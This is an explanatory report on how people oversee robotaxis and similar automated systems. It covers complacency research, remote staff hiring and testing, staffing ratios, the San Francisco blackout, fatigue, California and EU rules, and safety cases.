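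Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) found a similar problem with automation, which they called automation-induced complacency. Volunteers flew a simple flight simulation and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught only about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability varied. They had little trouble when watching the gauges was their only task. This fits later research, summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), which concluded that people give less attention to whatever a machine is already handling. Companies should therefore be wary of giving supervisors other work to fill quiet hours.

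The death in Tempe shows that a lapse of attention can be fatal. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone instead of monitoring the road. It also criticised Uber for not doing enough to counter complacency among its drivers. Robotaxi companies now take some precautions with their remote staff. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing, and Tesla uses software that detects inattentive operators. Waymo largely avoids the problem because its agents do not watch cars between requests.

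### Taking over after doing nothing

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies of how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car. The average across the studies was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The time varied strongly with the driver, the traffic and the kind of takeover.

A company should not plan around the 2.72 seconds, because drivers can resume control before they understand the scene. In the simulator experiment in *Highly automated driving*, drivers could read during the automated drive and had eight seconds to respond to a takeover request. Pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button counted as regaining control, but a startled driver can press a pedal well before working out why the request was made. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated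 driving* describes an experiment in which drivers had been allowed to sleep and had 30 seconds to respond before the car stopped. Koopman's estimate for a chaotic scene is longer, at 45 seconds or a minute.

These participants were also sitting in the car, or in a simulation of one, whereas a remote operator cannot feel the car move and sees only what the cameras show. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* comes closer to remote operation. Fifteen licensed drivers took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot, which restricts the view. Some of the alarms were false, and some runs included an oncoming car. The researchers measured awareness partly with a freeze probe, pausing the simulation and asking the driver what was going on. The sample is too small to settle much, but the method is useful because it measures how well drivers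 understand the situation, which takeover times do not. An operations centre could use freeze probes with recordings of real requests.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the human's job harder. She argued that designers automate a process because people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These usually include watching for the unexpected and taking over when it happens.

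Automation removes the practice that those tasks require. People lose manual skills they do not use, and they learn how a process behaves largely by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who has only watched for a year has had little chance to maintain those skills or learn how the process behaves. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the work requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

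Bainbridge also worried that later operators would lack the knowledge that the first people to monitor automated plants had gained by running them by hand. Robotaxi and truck companies are in a similar position now. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistance specialists, and Tesla prefers candidates who have worked in ride-hailing. Both companies are drawing on driving experience that their own services may make rarer.

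The argument applies to some overseers more than others. A decider who answers requests all day gets plenty of practice with ordinary ones. Skills are most likely to fade among responders who deal with serious crashes, and among the Waymo specialists who had used their tool for moving a car off a fast road only in training.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that is not possible. Bainbridge also noted that simulators are limited because nobody can program a fault that nobody has thought of, and therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to particular faults. Several robotaxi companies train staff with simulations. Waymo replays recorded events, and May Mobility recreates sessions that an agent handled badly. Both methods give staff good practice for events that have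 happened before.

### How companies choose and check their staff

The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe two kinds of requirement, which the table separates. A credential, such as a driving licence or a clean record, is evidence about a person's past. In a performance test, the person does the work, or something like it, and somebody judges the result.

| Company | Required at hiring | Tested before live work | Checked afterwards |
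|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Licence, five years' clean driving record, drug test, colour-vision and spatial tests | Certification test for each request type, with simulations | Sampled events, monthly coaching, retraining every six months |
| Tesla | US licence held for three years, clean record, drug test | Simulated real cases, with a passing score from a team lead | Random and weekly audits of sessions |
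| Aurora | US licence, five years' driving history, clean record, drug and alcohol screening | Skill assessments after shadowing and assisted practice | Performance measures, review of recorded sessions |
| May Mobility | US licence, remote operations experience, background check | Scored tests of policy knowledge and simulator work, then supervised live work | Managers' observation, review of logged interactions |
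| Motional | Background check | Supervised practice in a programme of about 60 days | Completed sessions, time to connect and resolve |
| Nuro | US licence, clean record | Qualification programme, not described in detail | Performance monitoring |
| Zoox | Licence, driving record check, drug screening, computer and communication skills | Training, with tests not described in detail | Regular tests and audits, live supervision |

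A driving licence shows that somebody once passed a driving test and knows the road rules of at least one place, but not that they can make sense of an unfamiliar junction on a screen within seconds. Waymo's colour-vision and spatial tests come closer to testing that skill. Its agents in the Philippines also need English at level B2, upper intermediate on a European scale, and training in the road rules of the places they serve. B2 should be enough to follow a normal conversation, and these agents do not handle the complex emergencies.

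The tests before live work are the most relevant evidence of competence. May Mobility describes the clearest sequence. Trainees must pass a standardised assessment of their knowledge and simulator performance, then work under close supervision with live vehicles, first on private roads and then on public ones. Waymo's systems prevent agents from using tools they aren't certified to use. But none of the seven companies gives its pass mark, the share of trainees who fail, or how often certified agents are wrong, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are.

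Later checks depend on what the company counts as good work. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional looks at whether agents complete sessions and how quickly. Measuring speed is useful because a stopped car can block a road, but it can also reward the quick approval that the experiments on automation bias showed to be a risk. Measuring completion is risky too. If a session counts as complete when the car drives on, an answer like the one in Austin would look fine until somebody compared it with the video.

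Waymo says that agents get "recertification training" every six months, but does not say whether they must pass the original tests again. It decertifies agents immediately after a mistake, which keeps them away from live cars until they have retrained but could also discourage them from reporting their own errors. Aurora, by contrast, says it investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result. It also protects staff who report safety concerns from retaliation.

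For their audit of Waymo, TÜV SÜD's staff spent several days watching training and daily work, but they checked the process and did not measure how often agents answer correctly.

None of the letters mentions testing staff with planted errors during ordinary work. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's bag. A remote assistance centre could occasionally add a recorded case with a known answer to the queue, without connecting it to a live car. This would show how often people catch rare mistakes when they are not expecting a test.

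### California's rules

California sets requirements for remote staff in the regulations it adopted on April 28, 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state finalised the text it had presented in February. The California DMV applies the same staff requirements to test vehicles and vehicles in public service.

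California asks much more of remote drivers than of remote assistants. Under the state DMV's *Express Terms*, a remote driver needs an individual permit and must have held a valid licence for three years. The driver must also have no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone, and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence, and the rule does not specify which country must have issued it.

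The department first planned to require permits for both. It dropped the permit for assistants after comments that they do not drive, and because individual permits would burden companies whose staff often change jobs, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The permit would not have tested how well anyone reads a traffic light, the skill at issue in Koopman's case of the misread red light. The department says the permit's purpose is to strengthen oversight of driving records, so it is a credential.

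California's performance rules apply to both groups. A company may assign someone a type of request or remote driving task only after training, assessing and certifying them for it. The training must cover the automated driving system, the tools, and when to pass a problem to someone else. The assessments must allow "sufficient evaluation of a person's readiness" for the work. The company designs and marks the test and records who has passed. The state receives an outline of the course but doesn't set a pass mark or send an examiner.

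The rules require more hands-on training for test drivers, who sit in the car, than for remote drivers. A test driver's course must include defensive driving, with practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The rules list no such training for remote drivers, although they are more likely to take over in the middle of a problem and can see and feel less.

### Germany, drones and the EU

Germany requires far more formal education. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving created the job of technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and deactivate it remotely. This is mostly a decider's work, with the added power to stop the vehicle. The 2022 ordinance implementing the law requires technical supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field, such as vehicle or electrical engineering. They also need a driving licence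 for the type of vehicle and training from its manufacturer.

An engineer may be better at recognising a failing sensor, but it is less clear why a degree would help anyone judge whether a bus has its stop arms out. An excellent former taxi driver without a degree could not take the job. The degree and the licence are credentials, while the manufacturer's training is the requirement closest to the actual work.

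In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of a company's flights as a whole, and a flight coordinator would watch flights in progress and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The company would train these people and decide whether they are qualified, while the government would check whether they pose a security risk. Not requiring a certificate makes sense if the aircraft fly themselves, since skill with the controls is then not the main thing an overseer needs. But the public would depend on the company's judgement of its own staff.

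The European Union's AI Act describes the abilities an overseer needs but does not say how to test them. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article names a qualification, an exam or a minimum score. The requirements come close to the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, because authority is part of causal power and designing for understanding is part of epistemic access.

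These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most of the Act, including these two articles, does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and ships' equipment, which have their own approval rules. EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those rules.

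Article 14 is more specific about AI that identifies people remotely by their face or other biometric data. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule guards against one person's mistake, but it does not test either person's ability.

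## How many people does oversight take?

Rules that set the number of overseers, like the EU's for face matches, are rare. Lawmakers usually leave staffing to the company, which has to weigh the cost of idle staff against the danger of having too few. The right number depends mostly on the role. A supervisor who must watch a car constantly can oversee only one, while a decider who answers occasional questions can serve dozens of cars.

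### Assigned vehicles or a shared queue

Giving each person a fixed set of vehicles takes more staff than having them share a queue, according to Rudin and colleagues. One person can keep track of only so many vehicles, so with fixed sets the number of staff has to grow in step with the fleet. In quiet periods, staff with fixed sets have too little to do and their attention slips. A shared queue lets fewer people cover a larger fleet, with less active oversight. A centre can also combine the two by having a small team share a queue for its own set of vehicles.

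Waymo, which uses a shared queue, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. With its fleet of 3,000, that was about 43 vehicles for each agent. The number of vehicles in service per agent was probably somewhat lower, because the fleet includes cars that are charging or under repair.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week, so even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of only 1 minute and 46 seconds on each ride. The agents therefore can't be driving the cars, as Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* also argues. The cars could still need help often, because that is enough time for five 20-second requests per ride.

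Waymo's fleet has grown since then, to 3,500 vehicles in June (Axios, *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*, 2026) and 4,000 to 4,500 in October (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents. If 70 were still on duty, each would now cover about 60 vehicles. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars were making fewer requests per mile as the software improved, and that staffing would change accordingly.

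Chinese companies started with far fewer vehicles per operator. According to Human Progress, regulators there long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, out of concern for traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement. Pony.ai, one of China's largest robotaxi companies, had one assistant for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one to 30 by the end of that year. Its fleet has since reached 1,975 vehicles, and the company says better technology lets its teams support larger fleets (*PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results*, 2026). At one assistant for every 30 vehicles, that fleet would need about 66 assistants on duty.

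These ratios are a poor way to rank companies. An operator responsible for three cars can plausibly watch all of them, whereas a Waymo agent sees a car only when it sends a request. A high ratio of cars to staff may mean the software is good, the company has cut its staff too far, or the staff have a narrower job.

### Queue arithmetic

To check whether a ratio of operators to vehicles is adequate, an outsider would need to know how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes. The companies keep their request rates secret, and Waymo also withholds its official ratio, so the numbers in this example are invented.

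Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. This creates 3,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps an average of 50 agents busy. Having 70 agents on duty should be enough, with 20 free at a typical moment.

The centre needs some spare agents because requests don't arrive evenly, but a large pool copes well with ordinary randomness. A. K. Erlang, a Danish engineer, worked out in 1917 how often callers to a telephone exchange would have to wait, and the same mathematics applies here. If requests arrive at random and vary in length around the one-minute average, fewer than one in 200 would have to wait for one of the 70 agents. With 55 agents, nearly four in ten would wait, but only for 12 seconds on average.

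Giving each agent a fixed set of cars works much worse with the same number of people. If each of the 70 agents looked after about 43 cars, about two-thirds of requests would arrive while the assigned agent was busy with another car. Those requests would wait nearly three minutes on average, while some other agents were free.

Now suppose that the cars send twice as many requests, or 100 a minute. The 70 agents can answer only 70 of them, so the backlog at first grows by 30 a minute. If the cars stand still while they wait, about 250 are out of action after ten minutes and nearly 800 after an hour. The growth slows because waiting cars send no further requests, and it stops at 900 cars, when the 2,100 still driving send only as many requests as the agents can answer. By then nearly a third of the fleet is out of action, although the service began with what looked like a comfortable margin.

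Longer requests increase the number of people needed, just as more frequent ones do. Calling a worried passenger, for example, takes much longer than confirming what a traffic light shows. An emergency may make requests both longer and more frequent. In KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, a Pony.ai remote assistant called Yu Fei describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, when the cars' fallback systems brought them to the roadside. Yu spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling any passengers still inside.

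The example is harsher than Waymo's normal service, because Waymo's cars usually keep driving after they send a request. A slow answer often doesn't delay the car, so the backlog matters only when a car has to wait.

### One person and many robots

Rudin and colleagues write that a company can set a ratio from the bottom up, by measuring how much work each person can handle, or from the top down, by testing the whole operation at a proposed ratio.

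Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the bottom-up method. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich defined fan-out as the number of robots one person can manage at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person must then spend on it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

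In the example, a car drives for 59 minutes and then needs an agent for one minute, so the fan-out is 60. A fleet of 3,000 cars therefore needs 50 people, the same number as before. A supervisor in the driver's seat can't neglect the car at all, so the fan-out is one.

This calculation assumes that the person is always ready for the next robot. Missy Cummings and P. J. Mitchell (2008) added the time that robots spend waiting, either in a queue or because the person has lost track of the situation. In their simulation, including this time lowered the number of drones that one person could manage by up to 67%, mostly because people lost track. In the robotaxi example, adding half a minute of waiting to each request lowers the fan-out from 60 to about 40, so the fleet needs about 75 people instead of 50.

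Field evidence suggests that one person can sometimes supervise far more robots than cautious estimates allow. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2025), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a commander who directed a swarm of drones and ground robots during a US military research exercise at an Army urban training site. They estimated the commander's workload throughout, dividing it into cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech components. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. They conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on real missions.

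The result probably does not carry over to robotaxis. The commander could give one order to a whole group of robots, which carried it out together, but a hundred taxis stuck at different junctions would each need separate attention. The exercise also covered individual missions, not months of routine shifts, and losing a robot from a swarm is less serious than injuring a taxi passenger.

Rudin and colleagues suggest that a company measure how often its staff are overloaded and lower the ratio if that is too often. As the swarm commander's success illustrates, this measurement doesn't show how much overload is acceptable. To find that out, the company would have to study what goes wrong when people are overloaded. Hospitals have done more of this work. In one intensive care study that Rudin and colleagues cite, patients' survival dropped significantly when nurses' workload rose above 52 points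 on a standard scale, and was better when it was below 40. A robotaxi company could look for a similar link between its agents' workload and their wrong answers, which would warn it before anybody got hurt.

### Testing the whole operation

The Federal Aviation Administration has used the top-down method for delivery drones. Under its criteria for commercial drones, a company proposes a ratio of aircraft to pilots and must show in tests that it can operate at that ratio across the full range of distances, weather and route complexity it plans for. The agency sets no limit on the ratio and does not ask how the company chose it. If the tests produce no failures, the company may fly at that ratio.

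This method tests the people, software and procedures together, so it can reveal problems that measuring one person's workload would miss. But finding no failures rules out only fairly common ones. For example, 300 test flights without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. A surge that comes once a year is unlikely to happen during the tests unless somebody stages one.

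Rudin and colleagues also say that a company could raise its ratio in steps until failures appear, and then settle near that threshold. This would find the limit under the conditions on the test days, but a company that runs near its limit on an ordinary day has little spare capacity for a bad one. Staging surges with simulated requests would be a safer way to find out how much spare capacity the centre needs.

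They add that a company needs a staffing ratio for every role, not just for remote assistants. A service with enough people to respond to requests from its cars can still have too few to talk to its passengers.

### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The outage tested Waymo's staffing. Waymo described what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) and gave more detail a month later in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services (Waymo (2026)).

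Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from an agent, and the car waits at the junction for an answer. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was small. Lights began to fail at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

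A pool of 70 agents could have handled the average load. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute confirmation, the work would have occupied an average of only about 20 agents between noon and the suspension.

The trouble probably came from requests arriving close together. Waymo says that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. In the worked example, 20 agents are free at a typical moment. If each of those 829 cars sent one extra one-minute request every 41 minutes, all 20 would be busy. A car in a blacked-out district may meet a dark traffic light every few minutes, so the queue could start to grow even if only a small share of the lights prompted a request. Requests exceeding the staff's capacity would explain why the service coped for five hours and then fell behind within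 one.

This is only a rough test. Waymo has not said how many agents were on duty that evening, and its figure of about 70 dates from two months later. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been waiting for a connection as well as for an agent, although Waymo blames the number of requests.

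The commission asked Waymo how many of its vehicles had stopped, counting any stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the area between noon and 11 p.m. In more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at most about 60 cars. Waymo says some of the stops were due to traffic that would have held up any driver, rather than dark traffic lights. It knows of two cases in which first responders moved one of its cars themselves.

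Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Waymo calls it a novel challenge, but Koopman's description seems fair because Waymo had some warning. The first lights had failed five hours before the surge, and at about 3 p.m. Waymo had begun returning cars to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. Even without predicting the blackout, Waymo could have noticed that hundreds of cars would soon need help with the same question.

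Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Neither change adds agents, but arithmetically, halving requests helps as much as doubling the staff, and it is much cheaper. Fewer requests also mean the software makes more decisions alone, which is the pressure Koopman warned about. Cummings, who now directs a research centre at George Mason University, thinks the outage shows that regulators need to set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

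Such surges can also happen without a power failure. Nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, and Chinese regulators responded by tightening their rules, according to Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). Robotaxis that share the same software can all develop the same problem at once, while human taxi drivers would mostly make mistakes separately.

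A company can prepare for a surge by finding more people or by reducing the work. Rudin and colleagues recommend floating staff who can move between teams, as nurses do at UCLA hospitals. Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they are stretched, it can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road early is probably the most dependable option, since it works even when every trained person is already busy.

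### Staffing a seat round the clock

Waymo's figure of 70 is the number of agents on duty at one time, which Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* mistakes for the total number employed. Somebody with a 40-hour contract might do 36 hours of productive work a week after breaks, training and coaching. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week then takes 168 ÷ 36, or nearly five people, and 70 seats take about 330. If those employees are also away for five weeks a year, each seat takes slightly more than five.

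The remote agents are also a small part of the workforce. Jalopnik reports that about 70 people work at each of Waymo's depots, where they park, charge and clean the cars.

The companies' letters to Senator Markey show different ways of covering the hours.

| Company | Length of shift | Pattern | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Alternates four days on, three off with three on, four off | Lunch and further breaks, away from the desk |
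| Tesla | About 8.5 hours, with 7.5 of active work | At most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, with 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | Daytime only | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours | Staggered shifts covering day and night | Agents can log out when tired |

Aurora's pattern averages 42 hours a week, so four people can cover a seat before allowing for breaks, holidays and illness. It also needs only two handovers a day. Waymo's example shifts overlap by an hour at each change, which adds three hours of staff time per seat each day but gives the outgoing agents time to brief the next ones. NASA's mission control also set aside an hour for handovers during space shuttle flights, according to Rudin and colleagues.

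### Fatigue

Longer shifts mean fewer handovers, but they probably make mistakes more likely. Simon Folkard and David Lombardi (2006) combined studies of workplace injuries and accidents and estimated that the risk was about 27% higher on a 12-hour shift than on an eight-hour one. An earlier review by Folkard and Philip Tucker (2003) found that the risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Aurora's night staff can work four nights in a row, and the review found that the risk rose over successive nights, to about 36% higher on the fourth than on the first.

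These findings come largely from industrial work, and a remote assistant's job is different. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it should make itself safe, so a slow reply from a tired specialist may do little harm, but a wrong reply is more worrying. Aurora's schedule also helps staff recover by giving them at least three days off after each run of shifts. But 12 hours is long for this kind of work. US rules normally prevent airlines from scheduling an aircraft dispatcher for more than 10 hours in a row.

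Tesla's 7.5 hours of active work look safer on this evidence, but shift length does not measure how hard people work. In the queue example, 70 agents are each busy for about 43 minutes an hour. With 55 agents, most requests still get a quick answer, but each agent is busy for nearly 55 minutes an hour. A company that looked only at waiting times might think the smaller team was just as good. May Mobility's rule of a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work limits this strain, however long the queue is.

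Fatigue rules also depend on people admitting that they are tired. All four companies let tired operators stop working. May Mobility says that taking a tired agent off duty is not disciplinary, and Aurora protects people from retaliation if they report fatigue. Waymo agents stop receiving requests as soon as they log out. Tesla says operators who report fatigue do not have to continue, but also that drowsiness on the job may lead to dismissal, so operators who are unsure which rule applies may not report that they are tired.

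### Uber's second operator

At first, Uber put two people in each of its self-driving test cars. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record how the software behaved. In late 2017, Uber gave the person behind the wheel a screen for recording events and removed the second operator.

The fatal crash in Tempe came a few months later, while the only operator was looking at a phone. The software had detected the victim, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it to rely on the operator in an emergency.

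In its final report in 2019, the NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent complacency, and traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could have checked recordings of its operators at work, but rarely did.

The investigators also found that the new screen had made monitoring the automation simpler, but that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the one who remained and removed a safeguard against complacency. They did not conclude that a second operator would have prevented the crash, though a second operator might well have objected to the first one using a phone.

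A study of workload alone could easily have supported Uber's decision to remove the second operator. That operator's official task was to record events, and a screen could take over most of that. Keeping the driver attentive was not in the job description, so nobody would have counted it as work. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car.

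## Who is responsible for the safety case, and what must they be able to judge?

Uber had no formal safety plan when it removed the second operator from its cars, so nobody had to show that the cars would still be safe with one operator. A safety case requires a company to write down its reasons for believing the service is acceptably safe, so that when a manager proposes a change, others can see which reasons it would weaken. One of Uber's reasons would have been that an attentive person would brake if the software did not, and the second operator would have been part of the evidence for that.

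### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stays stopped for a school bus that is loading children". Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results or records from the road. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a safety case is shaped like a tree, with one claim about the whole service at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches. Some engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of symbols from the University of York, and others write it in prose.

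The table shows one small, invented branch of a robotaxi's safety case, much simpler than a real one. The main claim is that the car, within its operational design domain, does not pass a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

| Sub-claim | Evidence before launch | Safety performance indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and reads its signals | Tests on recordings of buses, including in rain and low sun | Buses missed or recognised late, per 10,000 |
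| It stops in time | Simulated and test-track approaches | Late stops per 10,000 buses |
| It stays stopped until the signals are off | Simulated waits, with other traffic moving past | Early departures per 10,000 buses |
| Remote assistants do not release it early | Agents' scores on recorded bus cases | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions about buses |

The argument is that a car can pass a bus illegally only by failing to notice it, stopping too late, leaving too early or following bad advice. If all four sub-claims hold, the main claim should hold. This step deserves the most suspicion, because the tests behind each sub-claim can leave out a situation that nobody imagined. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street in September 2025 and stopped beside a school bus. It then turned across the front of the bus and drove down its other side, near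 children who were getting off. If the tests had covered only cars approaching a bus from the front or behind, they would have provided no evidence about this manoeuvre.

The company has to set a limit for each indicator in advance. Suppose the limit for early departures is one in 10,000 buses. If the rate goes above that, the company should treat the sub-claim as false until somebody shows otherwise, however good the results were before launch. The company also needs to count all illegal passes, whatever their cause, because a cause that nobody thought of will not show up in the other four indicators.

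### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

British nuclear and chemical plants already had to produce documents much like safety cases when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that staff routinely neglected the permit system that should have warned the night shift, and that government inspections were too superficial to reveal this.

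Cullen recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, showing that it had identified the major hazards, brought the risks under control and set up a management system that could keep them there. Under the older rules, a company could fit every required piece of equipment without working out how a fire would spread. Cullen wanted the company to satisfy itself first that its operations were safe. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore in regulations passed in 1992.

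A company can also produce a safety case without doing this thinking. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the independent Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for some 30 years was safe.

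Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by the organisation that runs the equipment. The review also proposed renaming them "risk cases". The name matters because people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

### Four separate jobs

The Nimrod safety case had an author, an owner, an independent assessor and someone to accept the remaining risk, and the Nimrod Review criticised people in all four roles. These roles require different abilities, and a company that merges them loses a check.

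The author, usually a team, builds the argument. The team must judge whether its list of hazards is complete and whether the tests resemble the real service. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, divides the competence this takes into five parts:

- knowledge of how the system works and fails
- knowledge of the safety standards
- experience of real operations and incidents
- understanding of the setting
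- judgement, which comes from seeing how earlier predictions turned out

Few people are strong in all five, so Siddique recommends combining specialists. For example, an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia. A care worker would know this, but a robotics engineer might not. In the school-bus example, a team could combine a camera engineer, who knows how low sun affects an image, with a bus driver, who knows that children run back for things they have dropped.

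The owner keeps the safety case true while the service runs. The owner should be a manager who can delay a software release, hire staff or take cars off the road, because without those powers they can only report that an indicator has gone over its limit. The owner also has to judge which claims a change affects. A new map, a cheaper camera or a smaller night shift can undermine a claim that nobody has checked since launch. For the Nimrod aircraft, the Ministry of Defence's project team owned the safety case but left most of the thinking to BAE.

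The independent assessor looks for ways the case could be wrong, so they need as much technical knowledge as the author and no stake in the launch date. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft, supported the sign-off without examining BAE's work properly. Good assessors will often disagree with good authors, so a company should worry if its assessor never objects. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident, for the same system.

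Some risk always remains, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. That person needs to understand how large the risk is, who bears it and what it would cost to reduce it further. After the Nimrod Review, the British armed forces appointed "duty holders", named officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. A robotaxi company could name an executive in the same way. But an executive cannot consent to the risk on behalf of a child getting off a bus, so the public also needs a regulator to decide whether it is tolerable. In California, the DMV does this when it grants a permit.

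### California's 14 elements

The federal government has for years invited self-driving companies to publish safety assessments, and most have submitted broad descriptions, according to Covington, a law firm that advises such companies. California's April 2026 rules go much further, because the DMV will evaluate the substance of a company's safety case before granting a permit.

The California DMV requires the argument to make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system poses no unreasonable risk, wording that closely matches a British defence standard. The evidence must cover five subjects, including functional safety (what happens when a part fails) and the safety of the intended function (harm done when every part works as designed). A car that correctly detects a school bus but drives past it falls under the second. The company must also address at least 14 elements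 and attach safety performance indicators to them. The table marks the elements that concern people.

| Element | People it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Use case, including fleet size and likely hazards | Road users and customers, in outline |
| 2. Operational design domain | None directly |
| 3. System design | None directly |
| 4. Integration with the vehicle | None directly |
| 5. Validation and verification testing | None directly |
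| 6. Safety-relevant human-machine interaction | Anyone who has to understand the vehicle's signals |
| 7. Safety management system | Managers and staff throughout the company |
| 8. Fleet operations and maintenance | Mechanics and depot staff |
| 9. Remote operations | Remote assistants and remote drivers |
| 10. Incident response and analysis | Response teams and investigators |
| 11. Post-crash response and data | Crash teams, passengers and others involved |
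| 12. First responder interactions | Police, fire and ambulance crews |
| 13. Cybersecurity | None directly |
| 14. Misuse mitigation | Passengers and owners |

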